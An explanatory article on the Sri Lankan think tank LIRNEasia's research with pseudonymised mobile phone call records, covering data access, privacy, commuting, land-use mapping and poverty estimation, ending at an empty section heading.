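# LIRNEasia's research with mobile phone records in Sri Lanka

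## How LIRNEasia obtained the phone records

LIRNEasia is a think tank in Colombo, Sri Lanka, that works on telecommunications and technology policy across Asia and the Pacific. From 2012 it persuaded several Sri Lankan mobile operators to share records of their customers' phone use, with the phone numbers replaced by codes. The records covered about ten million subscriptions in a country of about twenty million people. LIRNEasia's researchers used them to map commuting and land use around Colombo, estimate poverty, and forecast outbreaks of dengue, a viral fever spread by mosquitoes. The work is part of a movement usually called data for development, which has been active since about 2010. Its members want to put privately held digital records to public use in poorer countries, where censuses and surveys are expensive and infrequent.

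Rohan Samarajiva, LIRNEasia's chair, led the project, and Sriganesh Lokanathan ran the research team. Samarajiva had been writing about the privacy of telephone customers' records since at least 1992. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public body that pays for research in developing countries, funded two rounds of work. *Leveraging Mobile Network Big Data for Development in Sri Lanka* (Lokanathan, 2013) described the first as exploratory research for 2012 to 2014. The second ran from March 2015 to December 2017, the period covered by LIRNEasia's final report to IDRC, *Leveraging Mobile Network Big Data for Developmental Policy* (2017). Britain's Department for International Development (DFID) was also contributing by November 2015, according to the slides of LIRNEasia's *Public-interest uses of Big Data* (2015).

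The team needed people from several disciplines. *Big Data for Development in Sri Lanka* (Lokanathan, 2014) lists transport and data-mining specialists from the University of Moratuwa near Colombo, two economists from MIT, and Joshua Blumenstock, an American data scientist who later became prominent for predicting wealth from phone records. Programmers were hard to keep because private firms paid more. LIRNEasia told IDRC that it worked best to hire graduates who wanted a publication record for a doctorate abroad and to expect them to leave after about two years.

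### What the records contain

A call detail record (CDR) is the entry an operator's system creates each time a customer makes or receives a call, sends or receives a text, or uses the internet. Operators keep CDRs for billing. *Big Data to Improve Urban Planning* (Samarajiva, Lokanathan and colleagues, 2015) lists the main fields: the calling number, the number called, the base station (the mast and equipment the phone connected to), the time, the duration and some information about the handset. A CDR does not include what the two people said. Sri Lanka's operators generated about 100 million CDRs a day.

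Before researchers see such records, somebody has to disguise the phone numbers. Here is an invented example.

| Field | In the operator's system | In the researcher's copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calling number | 070 000 0001 | K7Q2X9 |
| Number called | 070 000 0002 | M4T8B1 |
| Base station | Colombo 217 | Colombo 217 |
| Start of call | 16 January 2013, 08:42 | 16 January 2013, 08:42 |
| Duration | 3 min 10 s | 3 min 10 s |

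Only the first two rows change. Every other call to or from 070 000 0001 also carries the code K7Q2X9, so a researcher can follow one phone for months without learning whose it is. Replacing numbers with codes in this way is called pseudonymisation. One common way to do it is hashing, in which a mathematical function turns each number into a string of characters, always the same string for the same number. *Mapping the Privacy-Utility Tradeoff in Mobile Phone Data for Development* (2018) illustrates this with a similar dummy table. A plain hash protects phone numbers only weakly, because there are few enough of them that anyone could hash them all and look up the match. An operator therefore has to mix in a key that it keeps secret.

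LIRNEasia's early slides call the data "anonymized", which overstates how well it protects people's identities. The names are gone, but each person's record of places and times remains, and these records are distinctive. *Mobile Phone Network Data for Development* (2013), a primer from UN Global Pulse, the United Nations' data-innovation unit, cites a study of 1.5 million subscribers in which four points of place and time were enough to single out 95% of them. Someone who already knew four such points about a neighbour could probably find that neighbour's record and read the rest of it.

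Call detail records (CDRs) give researchers an incomplete trail of a person's movements, because a record is created only when somebody uses the phone. If a person calls from home at seven and from the office at eleven, the records don't show the route or the time of departure. The locations are also coarse, since a record shows the base station and not the phone's position. According to UN Global Pulse, masts are usually 400 to 800 metres apart in dense areas and two to three kilometres apart in the countryside. Networks also shift traffic between base stations to balance the load, so a stationary phone can appear to move.

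LIRNEasia's researchers dealt with the gaps by interpolating between a phone's known positions and by pooling several months of data. This was good enough for studying people's daily movements in a city. The team had also hoped to study crowds and foot traffic, partly to advise on where to put government offices, but LIRNEasia reported that the data on individuals were too sparse.

Operators' networks produce better data for this purpose. A phone that is switched on repeatedly signals nearby base stations, even when it isn't being used, and the network records this in a visitor-location register. Those data would show where phones are at nearly all times, but they are bulky and not needed for billing, and operators let new entries overwrite old ones. Samarajiva and colleagues had no large set of them and called several months of pooled CDRs "an acceptable second-best solution".

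LIRNEasia also considered smartphones, whose satellite positioning and motion sensors provide detail that masts cannot, but rejected them on grounds of fairness. Even the cheapest handset generates CDRs, whereas smartphone data covers only people who own smartphones. According to LIRNEasia's 2015 slides, Sri Lanka had 107 mobile SIM cards per 100 people but only 26 internet users and 16 Facebook users. The figures for Bangladesh were 76, 10 and 9. Samarajiva (2017), in *Big data for development for the Global South*, illustrates the danger with Street Bump, a Boston app that uses a phone's motion sensor to detect potholes as its owner drives. In a city where one person in ten has a smartphone, the repair crews would go to the streets where the rich drive.

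This is a sound argument for using CDRs rather than smartphone data, but it doesn't prove that CDRs are fair. Samarajiva acknowledges that they miss people too. CDRs leave out people without phones and contain little data on those who seldom call. Pseudonymisation also often removes sex and age, so researchers cannot easily check who is missing.

### The terms of the deal

Samarajiva and colleagues give several reasons for operators to refuse. Companies do not want to lose a competitive advantage or the chance to sell the data themselves, they fear a scandal if personal details leak, and they see no reason to pay for pseudonymising records and managing legal agreements for outsiders. Lokanathan recalled that getting the chief executives to agree had been "the easy part". LIRNEasia then met with the lawyers, marketing departments, business analysts and network engineers. The discussions kept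 returning to whether the data would reveal business secrets and whether the regulator would object. Nobody could be sure about the regulator, because the rules on secondary use of such data were ambiguous.

LIRNEasia signed a strict non-disclosure agreement with each operator and merged the operators' data sets. The merged data gave a fuller picture of the population. It also eased the first worry, because a map based on all the operators' customers reveals little about any one operator's.

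LIRNEasia received CDRs for calls, the equivalent records for text messages, and records of internet access and prepaid airtime top-ups. The top-up records are useful because the amounts people load on to their phones give some indication of what they can afford. The companies had to pseudonymise the records, and in 2015 LIRNEasia was still looking for ways to reduce that work. LIRNEasia kept no table matching codes to phone numbers.

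Lokanathan put the operators' combined subscriber base at about ten million, or more than half of Sri Lanka's population. Sri Lanka had 107 SIMs for every 100 people, so some people held two or more, and a person with one SIM from each of two operators would appear in the merged data as two people. The ten million subscriptions therefore belonged to somewhat fewer than ten million people.

LIRNEasia's main accounts of the data do not name the operators that took part. Lokanathan wrote of "multiple" operators in 2013, as did Samarajiva and colleagues in 2015. Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026), who use the 2013 CDRs in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, mention only "two leading Sri Lankan mobile operators". The omission is understandable, since the companies feared bad publicity, but it means outsiders cannot look up whether the participating networks were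 stronger in towns or among richer customers, and so cannot independently judge how the sample is skewed.

These accounts also don't mention notifying subscribers or asking for their consent. In an October 2013 post, LIRNEasia left open the question of consent but was fairly hopeful, since operators already managed millions of customers cheaply through their own networks and could use the same channels to ask permission. By 2017 Samarajiva had given up on the idea. He argued that a single base station holds data on thousands of people, many of whom merely passed through its range, and that notifying them all and letting them inspect and correct their entries would cost so much that nobody could use the data. He thought consent at sign-up would be no better, because lawyers would draft a form covering every use the company could imagine, customers would sign it, and only outside researchers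 would be shut out. He has a point about the forms, but his argument about cost applies to individual notices with rights of correction. It doesn't rule out a public announcement, which would have been cheaper and would have told customers the research existed.

### Other routes to the same records

LIRNEasia's arrangement was one of several that people in the data-for-development movement were trying at the time. The French operator Orange went further towards open release, making millions of CDRs from Ivory Coast and Senegal available to researchers through its Data for Development challenges. IBM's researchers compared five months of records for 500,000 Orange users with Abidjan's 85 bus routes. They proposed four new routes and one extension, which they calculated would cut travel time by 10%. Another team used records of five million customers to map poverty in Ivory Coast, where no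 full population survey had appeared since the civil war. LIRNEasia saw a weakness in this approach because researchers could be working far from the countries they studied. Samarajiva believed that people who know the place need to check the findings, and that officials are more likely to act on them when local researchers present them.

A second way to share phone records is for the operator's own analysts to process them and give outsiders only aggregate figures. *Mobile Privacy and Big Data Analytics* (2018), from the operators' worldwide trade association, GSMA, describes operators using in-house analytics in this way to supply insights into how people move. In *Big Data for Social Sciences* (2017), a study of poverty in Bangladesh, only employees of Grameenphone, the country's largest operator, and its parent Telenor handled the detailed records, and they passed on averages for each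 base station. Under this arrangement, outsiders can get only what the company agrees to compute, and one company's analysts will not normally see a rival's records. LIRNEasia, by contrast, could merge several operators' data and return to the data years later with new questions.

These differences became a public dispute during the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Researchers wanted CDRs to see where travellers from infected areas were going, but after months of talks they still had none. GSMA (2014) issued guidelines that November on the privacy standards operators would apply if they used subscribers' data for the response. An October leader in The Economist, which LIRNEasia reposted as *Give big data, or be forced* (2014), had already called on governments to require operators to give approved researchers access. The magazine's news report, *Ebola and big data*, described how this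 would work, with regulators in each country issuing the order and selected researchers signing agreements on how they could use the data. The World's *How 'big data' could help stop the spread of Ebola* (2014) reported that Kenneth Cukier, an Economist journalist, attributed the failure to share the data to a lack of leadership and blamed the operators, the governments, the UN and the trade association.

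The Economist acknowledged that privacy was a legitimate worry, especially in countries that had recently been through a civil war, but thought that anonymising and aggregating the data would address it. The worry applies to Sri Lanka, where civil war had ended only in 2009.

LIRNEasia preferred to make it easier for companies to say yes. To reduce the cost and risk of each negotiation, Samarajiva's team drafted guidelines whose wording companies could copy into their contracts. The team also appealed to the companies' self-interest. Helani Galpaya, LIRNEasia's chief executive, suggested in 2013 that Sri Lanka's operators set up a jointly owned company to analyse their pooled data. LIRNEasia later sketched a version in which the company would sell products such as credit scores for people without paperwork and pay the operators a share of the revenue. It would also do public-interest research,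 which would put the operators in a stronger position to ask the regulator for clear rules. The Communication Initiative's 2016 summary of the project, *Leveraging Mobile Network Big Data for Developmental Policy*, reported its conclusion that trust was the foundation for getting private data into public use.

The people whose calls make up the data are not party to this arrangement. It also depends on goodwill, so it can fail when goodwill is lacking, even in an emergency. LIRNEasia soon had a chance to test whether its success could be repeated elsewhere.

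### The attempt in Bangladesh

The second IDRC grant was supposed to extend the work to Dhaka. After the project began, Bangladesh's mobile operators renewed their licences, and the new terms limited what data they could share. LIRNEasia went to the Prime Minister's Office, which steered the team towards electricity instead and helped it to get household consumption data. Terrorist attacks in July 2016 then set the negotiations back because national security took precedence.

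Even electricity records were slow to obtain. One of Dhaka's two supply companies had sixteen zonal offices, and some of their heads saw no point in the research and would not spare staff to extract the records. Moinul Zaber, a computer scientist at the University of Dhaka, eventually set up a data laboratory at the university with LIRNEasia's help. The plan was to use the electricity results to help obtain phone data. This had not worked by the end of the project, and LIRNEasia told IDRC that the experience left "some doubt about the future of big data research in Bangladesh".

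LIRNEasia had similar trouble outside Bangladesh. In its March 2018 post *Big data for social good*, it acknowledged that meetings with operators in several countries had not produced the additional data it wanted. So the voluntary model worked once, in Sri Lanka, LIRNEasia's home country, where it could meet repeatedly with every department of every operator. The failure in Bangladesh does not quite show that governments should compel operators to share data, because the state's own licence terms prevented sharing there, and a government that writes such terms is unlikely to order it.

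### The models in use now

Practice has since moved towards keeping the records on the operators' own systems. In the GSMA report *Mobile data for humanitarian action*, Colquhoun, Lozano and colleagues (2026) identify five models, from direct release of data to analysis by the provider. They judge that the models which leave sensitive data in the operator's systems can better limit the risks, though the GSMA, as an operators' association, has an interest in that conclusion. Tools for this approach now exist. For example, FlowKit, open-source software from the Swedish non-profit Flowminder, runs on the operator's own machines and releases only aggregate figures. Flowminder first installed it in Ghana and Haiti, and it has since spread to several other markets in Africa and Asia.

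The World Bank's *Memorandum of Understanding template (English)* has more than one version for governments to adapt. Under Model A, the raw CDRs stay on the operator's servers and the national statistics office gets secure access to process them there. Model B is for countries where operators still share the raw records directly. Ghana Statistical Service (2023) publishes its own template, in which an operator gives a technical partner access to pseudonymised CDRs to produce national statistics. This arrangement is the closest of the three to LIRNEasia's, but it serves a permanent public body. All three take the form of agreements rather than orders.

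It is unclear whether any of this has made access to phone records routine. During the COVID-19 pandemic, operators and governments used aggregate movement figures from more than 40 countries, but Colquhoun and colleagues note that widespread adoption by institutions did not follow. In 2026, LIRNEasia's researchers were still publishing work on call records from 2013.

### LIRNEasia's place in the movement

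LIRNEasia's 2018 claim that it had been "alone in the field" six years earlier is too strong. By 2012, researchers led by Sweden's Karolinska Institute had tracked 1.9 million SIM cards in the aftermath of Haiti's 2010 earthquake, and others had followed nearly 15 million Kenyan subscribers to see how travel spreads malaria. LIRNEasia differed from these groups because it was a policy institute in the country it studied, had data from several operators at once, and already knew the officials who might use the results.

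That gave LIRNEasia a place in international discussions where, Samarajiva complained, researchers from poorer countries were mostly missing. In September 2015 it set up a 17-member advisory council to review its methods and suggest new work. The members included Blumenstock; Linus Bengtsson, a co-founder of Flowminder; Hetan Shah of Britain's Royal Statistical Society; and Linnet Taylor of the University of Amsterdam, who had argued that phone data could harm groups of people even with every name removed. No member was listed as coming from a mobile operator. At its first meeting, in Colombo in January 2016, the council talked mostly about how to staff and fund the programme once grants ran out, including whether LIRNEasia might sell services to private firms.

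Samarajiva sat on the privacy advisory group of UN Global Pulse and received a second term. In February 2017 LIRNEasia and the University of Tokyo won one of the first ten research grants from the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, an alliance that promotes new data sources for tracking the UN's development goals. Their project would use targeted surveys to calibrate findings from the phone records. Galpaya joined the partnership's board that July.

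## Commuting and land use in Colombo

The city of Colombo has about 555,000 residents, but far more people are there on a working day. One of LIRNEasia's first uses of the phone records was to find out how many people came into the city and from where.

### Finding home and work

Samarajiva and colleagues treated 9 pm to 5 am as home time and 10 am to 3 pm as work time. They matched each base station to one of Sri Lanka's roughly 330 Divisional Secretariat divisions, the administrative areas below the district. For each SIM, they counted the days on which it appeared in each division during home time, regardless of how many calls the owner made there that day, and took the division with the most days as the owner's home. They identified the workplace in the same way, using work time.

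Here is an invented SIM over one month.

| Division | Nights seen, 9 pm–5 am | Days seen, 10 am–3 pm | Records, 10 am–3 pm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maharagama | 19 | 7 | 9 |
| Colombo | 1 | 14 | 22 |
| Kaduwela | 2 | 1 | 40 |

The method puts this person's home in Maharagama and workplace in Colombo. If the researchers had counted records instead of days, forty calls on a single day would have put the workplace in Kaduwela. "Work" here means the place where someone usually is in the middle of the day, so it includes schools and universities. The method will therefore swap home and work for night-shift workers.

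By this measure, commuters made up 47% of Colombo's daytime population, with 27% coming from ten neighbouring divisions and 20% from further away. About 87% of the city's residents stayed there during the day, which implies a daytime population of roughly 900,000. The south and centre of the city drew people in, as did a few industrial zones outside it. The north, where the city's poor are concentrated, had fewer people at midday on weekdays than at midnight.

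Samarajiva and colleagues report that the busy areas on their map correlated with the findings of a conventional transport survey that had cost more than $300,000. They do not name the survey or say how strong the correlation was, so it is hard to judge how well the survey supports their map.

The commuting figures were also relevant to the debate over how to govern the city. In 2011 the Ministry of Urban Development had proposed a metropolitan corporation covering Colombo and a few of its neighbours, with about 1.04 million people. Samarajiva and colleagues thought it should include all ten neighbouring divisions, since at least one in seven residents of each went into the city daily. In Sri Jayawardenepura Kotte, on the eastern border, nearly one in four did. They gave the enlarged area's population as 2,036,855, but accidentally left out Moratuwa, one of the ten. Including it brings the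 total to 2.2 million.

The existing boundaries look arbitrary. The eastern one follows wetlands that no longer exist, and the northern one follows a river that now has many bridges. Samarajiva (2016) added that commuters impose costs on the city that its revenues don't reflect, and that fragmented local government makes it hard to plan transport, flood control and waste collection. But commuting data can't determine where a metropolis should end. The share of residents travelling into the city falls gradually from 24% in Kotte to 14.5% in Kesbewa, with no obvious cutoff, and a fifth of the daytime population came from beyond all ten divisions.

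### Checking the population estimates

These results depend on locating people's homes correctly, which LIRNEasia could check against the census. Fit is usually measured by R², the share of the variation in one quantity that another accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit. Across the country's divisions, the number of phone users whose homes LIRNEasia had located gave an R² of 0.59 with the original method and 0.77 with a later one. When LIRNEasia scored the reliability of each user's home location, the most reliable fifth of users gave 0.80 and the least reliable fifth 0.65. Madhawa, Lokanathan and colleagues (2015) report in *Using mobile network big data for land use classification* that the original method reached 0.8 within Western Province, which contains Colombo. The commuting results are therefore more reliable than the national figure of 0.59 suggests.

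Phone use rises faster than population as places get denser. A model that allowed for this explained 93% of the variation in population density between divisions, compared with 84% for a straight-line model.

By then Facebook, working with Columbia University and the World Bank, had released free population maps of several countries, including Sri Lanka, at a finer resolution than base stations allow. LIRNEasia told IDRC that the maps made some of its own research redundant. Its remaining advantage was that phone records can show how the population shifts from one day or hour to the next.

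The Nallur festival draws crowds to the northern city of Jaffna for 25 days each August. LIRNEasia compared the festival period with the two months on either side and found 25–30% more visitors than usual, mostly from the districts of Colombo, Kilinochchi and Vavuniya. Jaffna town was the most popular place over the whole festival, but on the main day more visitors were in Nallur itself. The phone records were too sparse for studying crowds but good enough to count visitors to a whole division.

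### Land use from the timing of calls

The hours at which people use a base station give some idea of the land use around it, because offices are busy on weekday mornings and homes in the evening. Madhawa and colleagues used one month of records for nearly ten million SIMs to count the people using each base station in each hour, which didn't require following anyone from one station to another. They removed public holidays and averaged the remaining days into a typical week, giving each station 168 hourly values. They then rescaled these values so that busy and quiet stations with the same weekly pattern would look alike.

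Many of the 168 numbers carry the same information, because a station that is busy at ten on Tuesday is probably busy at eleven too. Principal component analysis removes this repetition. It rewrites each station's week, *A*, as a sum of 168 patterns that all stations share:

*A* = *c*₁*v*₁ + *c*₂*v*₂ + … + *c*₁₆₈*v*₁₆₈

All stations share the same patterns *v* but have different weights *c*. The 15 patterns that explained the most variation between stations together accounted for 95% of it, so the researchers kept those and discarded the rest as noise.

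The researchers then sorted the stations into three groups with the k-means algorithm. It starts with three provisional centres, assigns every station to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its stations, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. In one group, phone activity peaked between 10 am and noon on weekdays and dropped at weekends. In another, it peaked between 7 and 9 pm and was highest on Sundays. The third group fell in between. They labelled the groups commercial, residential and mixed. They had chosen the number three because they had these uses in mind, so the analysis is not evidence that Colombo has exactly three kinds of district.

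The researchers' land-use map of Colombo district looks plausible. It shows a commercial centre that extends well south of the old business quarter, and a mostly residential north. It also shows an unexpected commercial patch in the district's far north-eastern corner, where the researchers then found a government export-processing zone. This is the best evidence for the method, because the algorithm's input did not include the zone's location. To check the rest of the map, the researchers relied on visual inspection and their own knowledge of the city, and they called the lack of systematic validation a major shortcoming.

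Samarajiva and colleagues compared the map, which describes 2013, with the city's 1985 zoning plan and its plan for 2020. Commercial activity had spread far beyond the areas planners had set aside for it. The researchers attributed the city's loss of residents to owners converting houses into business premises. The census did record a fall from 647,100 people in 2001 to 561,314 in 2012. But a zoning plan shows only what planners intended, and one phone map can't show how the same streets were used ten years earlier. To show conversion, the researchers would have needed a second phone map from another date.

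The method also cannot identify the kind of business. A hospital or a ministry would probably look much like an office block. Samarajiva and colleagues accepted this and suggested using the maps to choose places for inspectors to visit. That seems reasonable, since the analysis costs little and official industry surveys came only every three or four years.

The classification worked least well for mixed areas, because many stations fitted the third group poorly. Madhawa and colleagues tried to rank them by dividing each station's distance from the commercial pattern by its distance from the residential one. They interpreted high scores as more commercial, although a higher score in the printed formula means a station is more residential.

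LIRNEasia later dropped the three categories and modelled each station's week as a blend of the commercial and residential patterns, which fitted closely, with an average R² of 0.962. The new map showed commercial activity decreasing gradually inland but staying high along the main roads out of the city. LIRNEasia had also hoped to detect nightlife and leisure districts. The close fit suggests either that few base stations serve mainly such areas or that people there don't use their phones much. Another algorithm, which did not need the number of groups set in advance, found several types of commercial area, but LIRNEasia could not match each group to a particular land use.

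### The airport expressway

In October 2013 the government opened a 26-kilometre toll road from Colombo to Katunayake, where the main international airport is. The road cost about $321 million. LIRNEasia had phone records from August to November of that year, so it could compare travel before and after the opening. Blumenstock, Maldeniya and Lokanathan (2017), in *Understanding the Impact of Urban Infrastructure*, used one operator's records of about nine million subscribers. They counted a trip whenever a phone appeared near the centre of Colombo and later the same day near Negombo, a city beside the airport, or the reverse.

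After adjusting for the day of the week and existing trends, the researchers found that median travel time fell by about 26 minutes on the toll road's route and by about 8 minutes on the old main road, which had lost some of its traffic. It hardly changed on the coastal road. The method overestimates travel times because people may make their last call well before setting off and their next one well after arriving, but the comparison is still valid if that delay stayed the same. Restricting the analysis to the most active fifth of users, whose trips are easier to time, gave similar results.

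It is less clear whether people travelled more. Daily trips rose about 6%, from 26,684 to 28,347. Blumenstock and colleagues call this a modest but statistically significant increase, whereas LIRNEasia's final report to IDRC, from the same year, calls the change insignificant. The data end about a month after the opening, which is too early to show whether the road attracted new drivers until congestion returned, as often happens with new roads.

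The researchers also struggled to tell which road people took. Few base stations served only one of the three roads, and the simplest rule could classify only about 40% of trips. Depending on the rule, the method assigned between 1,400 and 3,300 trips a day to the toll road before it had opened. Blumenstock and colleagues acknowledge this error but argue that the change over time is still informative, because the same people would have kept making those trips. LIRNEasia planned to check the results against toll receipts and traffic counters, but the published study does not include such a check.

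### Whether commuting reveals incomes

Kreindler and Miyauchi (2021), in *Measuring Commuting and Economic Activity Inside Cities with Cell Phone Records*, wanted to get more out of commuting data. Both are economists who had worked with LIRNEasia as research associates. Their idea was that if a workplace draws more people than its distance from their homes would lead one to expect, it probably pays well. They estimated this equation for every pair of base stations:

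log(share of people living at *i* who work at *j*) = *a*ⱼ − *b* × log(travel time from *i* to *j*) + *h*ᵢ

The term *h*ᵢ absorbs whatever is particular to the home area, *b* measures how strongly travel time deters people, and *a*ⱼ measures the pull of the workplace. If workers choose jobs by weighing wages against travel and personal taste, *a*ⱼ rises in proportion to the logarithm of the wage. The method's advantage is that it needs no income data, whereas a machine-learning model must be trained on places whose incomes are already known.

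The researchers used LIRNEasia's records for Colombo and records from a separate project of the Asian Development Bank and the University of Tokyo for Dhaka. A household survey in Dhaka recorded incomes, so they could test the predicted wages directly there. The R² across 88 areas of the city was 0.25. That is low, but a machine-learning model with 498 measures from phone and geographic data did hardly better in the same test. The survey itself was noisy, with fewer than 50 respondents in a quarter of the areas.

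Colombo had no comparable income survey, so Kreindler and Miyauchi used an asset index, which scores relative wealth from the housing and amenities recorded in the census. For each area, they averaged the predicted wages of the places where residents worked and compared the result with the index. The R² was 0.77, compared with 0.55 for the same test in Dhaka.

Much of the Colombo figure comes from the contrast between a richer city and poorer outskirts. Within ten kilometres of the centre the R² was only about 0.2, so the method would be little help in telling one inner neighbourhood from another. In Dhaka, the size of each base station's coverage area predicted residents' assets better than the wage model did, with an R² of 0.71, because operators put up more masts where there is more activity. Counting masts lacks the wage model's theoretical basis, but it could be a starting point for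 someone who only wants a rough map of wealth.

The location data are also less reliable at finer geographic scales. For single base stations in and around Colombo, Kreindler and Miyauchi's population estimates matched the census with an R² of only 0.49.

### Calling communities

LIRNEasia also used the records to study which parts of the country are most closely linked by phone calls. In *Understanding communities using mobile network big data*, Madhawa, Lokanathan and colleagues (2015) took a month of calls between customers of one operator, with nearly five million SIMs, and counted the calls between each pair of 2,549 base stations. They then grouped the stations to maximise modularity, a score that is high when there are many more calls within groups than chance would produce.

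The best division had eleven groups, each of which formed a compact block on the map, although the algorithm had no information about location. Only two of Sri Lanka's nine provinces, the Northern and the Southern, closely matched a group. Samarajiva and colleagues counted Uva, in the south-east, as a third match. In the Eastern Province, the area around the port of Trincomalee formed its own group, while the districts to the south joined Polonnaruwa, a mainly Sinhalese inland district. The researchers attributed this to the rice belt that these districts share.

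Madhawa and colleagues wrote that their work "clearly shows" the Northern and Eastern provinces to be separate communities. This bears on the civil war because the Tamil Tigers had claimed the two provinces together as a Tamil homeland. The government kept the provinces merged from 1987 to 2007. Northern Province is 94% Tamil, while Eastern Province is 39% Tamil, 37% Muslim and 23% Sinhalese.

This conclusion goes too far, because calling patterns are weak evidence for a finding that could affect whole ethnic groups. People mostly phone others who live nearby, so almost any large region will split into compact blocks. The researchers could split the Colombo block into five more by running the algorithm again. The map might help officials decide which towns should share a service, but Tamils in Jaffna and Batticaloa could want a common government even if they seldom phone each other.

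### Use by planners

The main policy LIRNEasia claims to have influenced is the Western Region Megapolis plan, a master plan for transport and development in Western Province, which produces about 45% of Sri Lanka's GDP. According to LIRNEasia's final report, the planners invited Lokanathan to take part and used the phone analyses to argue for reducing congestion in Colombo and for developing areas on the edge of the province that had strong links to their surroundings. The Urban Development Authority asked for a study of commuting to and from Peliyagoda and Ragama, north of the city, and LIRNEasia says the authority used it as evidence in planning the next phase.

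LIRNEasia's account of the invitation and the requests is specific enough to believe. It is weaker evidence of how much difference the work made, because LIRNEasia was writing to the body that had paid for the research and doesn't identify a decision that would have gone differently without the phone data. Colombo's traffic jams were evident without records from ten million SIMs. LIRNEasia says that its results for the city of Kandy often confirmed what another team of planners had already learned from costly studies. That agreement supports the method, but in those cases the planners already had the findings.

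Phone data could have been more useful between surveys. Blumenstock and colleagues report that officials measured congestion by timing particular vehicles between junctions, which was laborious and done infrequently, and that planners had little confidence in Google's traffic data.

### Later transport research

Transport researchers at the University of Moratuwa have continued the work. In *An assessment of mobile network big data-based insights for transport planning*, Maldeniya, Lokanathan and Kumarage (2016) examined how phone data could supplement the usual planning process. In the most thorough test, *Enhancing Travel Demand Forecasting Using CDR Data*, Jeewanthi and Kumarage (2025) tried to reproduce a full travel survey from phone records. The study is not independent of LIRNEasia, because both researchers had been on its project team and LIRNEasia supplied the data, which covered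 400,000 callers in Western Province in June 2013.

The researchers used the phone records to identify each person's home, workplace and other regular stops, and counted movements between them as trips. They compared the results with a 2013 survey of 44,000 households in the same province, a much better benchmark than the earlier studies had. For journeys between home and work, the phone and survey totals for pairs of districts agreed with an R² of 0.97. For the smaller Divisional Secretariat divisions, the R² was 0.80 for where trips began and 0.85 for where they ended. The inferred routes had a correlation of 0.83 with those from a standard traffic model.

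The trip counts themselves are less encouraging, even after the authors had scaled them up to the whole population.

| Trips between home and work | Phone estimate | Survey | Phone as share of survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within Colombo district | 290,039 | 1,150,559 | 25% |
| Within Gampaha district | 148,854 | 763,714 | 19% |
| Kalutara to Colombo | 12,076 | 72,925 | 17% |
| Gampaha to Colombo | 21,538 | 154,907 | 14% |
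| Colombo to Gampaha | 18,658 | 152,107 | 12% |

The R² is high because most trips in both sources stay within a district, and those few large totals dominate the calculation. But the phone method finds only a quarter of the survey's trips within Colombo district and an even smaller share of trips between districts, including the long commutes into the city that planners most need to know about. Part of the reason may be a filter that discarded any apparent movement faster than 40 km/h. It was meant to remove the false movements that appear when a network balances its load, but it could also remove real trips by train or on fast roads. The researchers chose the 40 km/h limit because it brought the phone data closest to the household survey, so the survey was not a fully independent test either.

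## Estimating poverty and forecasting dengue

The commuting studies used only the places and times of people's calls. Operators' records also include how long people talk, how many others they talk to and how much credit they load, all of which could depend on income. LIRNEasia hoped to use this information to find poor areas in the time between official surveys.

Sri Lanka's Department of Census and Statistics surveys about 25,000 households every three years, which gives reliable poverty figures for districts but for nothing smaller. The department and the World Bank estimated poverty in the smaller Divisional Secretariat divisions by combining the 2012/13 survey with the 2012 census in a statistical model. The resulting headcount index is the estimated share of each division's people living below the official poverty line, then 3,264 rupees per person a month. It measures consumption poverty,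 which is judged by what households spend or consume.

### The first attempt

LIRNEasia first looked for phone measures that correlated with the headcount index across the whole country. It used principal component analysis to reduce the records to a few summary scores. The best score had a correlation of about −0.40 with poverty, so it accounted for only 16% of the variation. A much simpler measure, the average size of what LIRNEasia calls a "machine refill" (presumably an electronic top-up), had a correlation of −0.575 and accounted for 33%. This correlation is negative because people in poorer areas topped up by smaller amounts.

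Researchers elsewhere had suggested that richer customers load large sums occasionally and poorer ones load small sums often. In Sri Lanka, however, most people topped up with scratch cards, which came in only a few denominations. The records also show when a customer used a card, not when they bought it. A shopkeeper who buys ten cards on payday and uses one every three days looks the same in the records as a labourer who can afford only one card at a time. The strongest result came from machine refills, which would have avoided these distortions if they were electronic.

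LIRNEasia also suspected that its data represented some areas better than others, but correcting for this barely helped. It concluded that one poverty rate per large division was too little information for a reliable model, and "temporarily abandoned" the work.

### Predicting census attributes

The team then tried instead to predict facts about homes and people, such as floor materials, lighting and schooling, which the census publishes for the much smaller Grama Niladhari divisions. *Predicting population-level socio-economic characteristics* (Surendra, Lokanathan and colleagues, 2018) describes their attempt in Northern Province. Because of the civil war, the 2012 census was the first since 1981 to cover the whole province. The population was also changing quickly. The UN estimated that 482,000 people had returned there between April 2009 and November 2012.

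The researchers calculated 13 measures of three kinds from the CDRs of about 600,000 subscribers. Consumption measures cover the number and duration of calls. Social measures cover how many people a subscriber talks to, how often, and how far away they live. Mobility measures include the number of base stations a subscriber visits and the radius of gyration, roughly how far from home the subscriber usually ranges. For each of about 250 base stations, the researchers averaged each measure across the station's users and compared it with 58 census attributes of the surrounding area.

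Mobility measures were the most informative and consumption measures the least. Areas where people had more contacts and visited more base stations had more graduates and more tiled floors, with rank correlations in the range the researchers called strong (0.40 to 0.75). But areas where people travelled further from home, or had more distant contacts, were poorer and had more houses with palm-leaf walls. An earlier study in a Latin American country had found the opposite. Surendra and colleagues attributed the Sri Lankan pattern to the war, which had scattered poor families and their relatives.

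That is plausible, but geography could produce the same pattern. Jaffna district is densely populated and has more than half of the province's base stations, while three of the other four districts have fewer than 100 people per square kilometre. In thinly populated areas, people have to travel further and pass fewer base stations on the way. The researchers acknowledged that their models did not account for population density. Some census attributes are also ambiguous signs of wealth. The researchers had assumed that solar lighting indicated prosperity, but it was more common in poor areas, perhaps because those areas had no mains electricity.

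For each census attribute, the researchers tested all 512 combinations of eight phone measures and the density of mobile users, and kept the best model. Choosing the best of so many models tends to exaggerate how well that model would do in new places. The researchers charted only the models with an adjusted R² above 0.3 and said their results were well below those from Latin America. Adding call duration, the only consumption measure in these models, improved the adjusted R² by at most two percentage points.

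A conference paper with the same title by Fernando, Surendra and colleagues (2018) also covered Western Province, which the war had left relatively untouched. People there had different social and mobility patterns from northerners of similar socio-economic status. A model trained around Colombo could therefore misjudge poverty in the north, where officials had the least data to correct the error.

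### From phone records to a national poverty map

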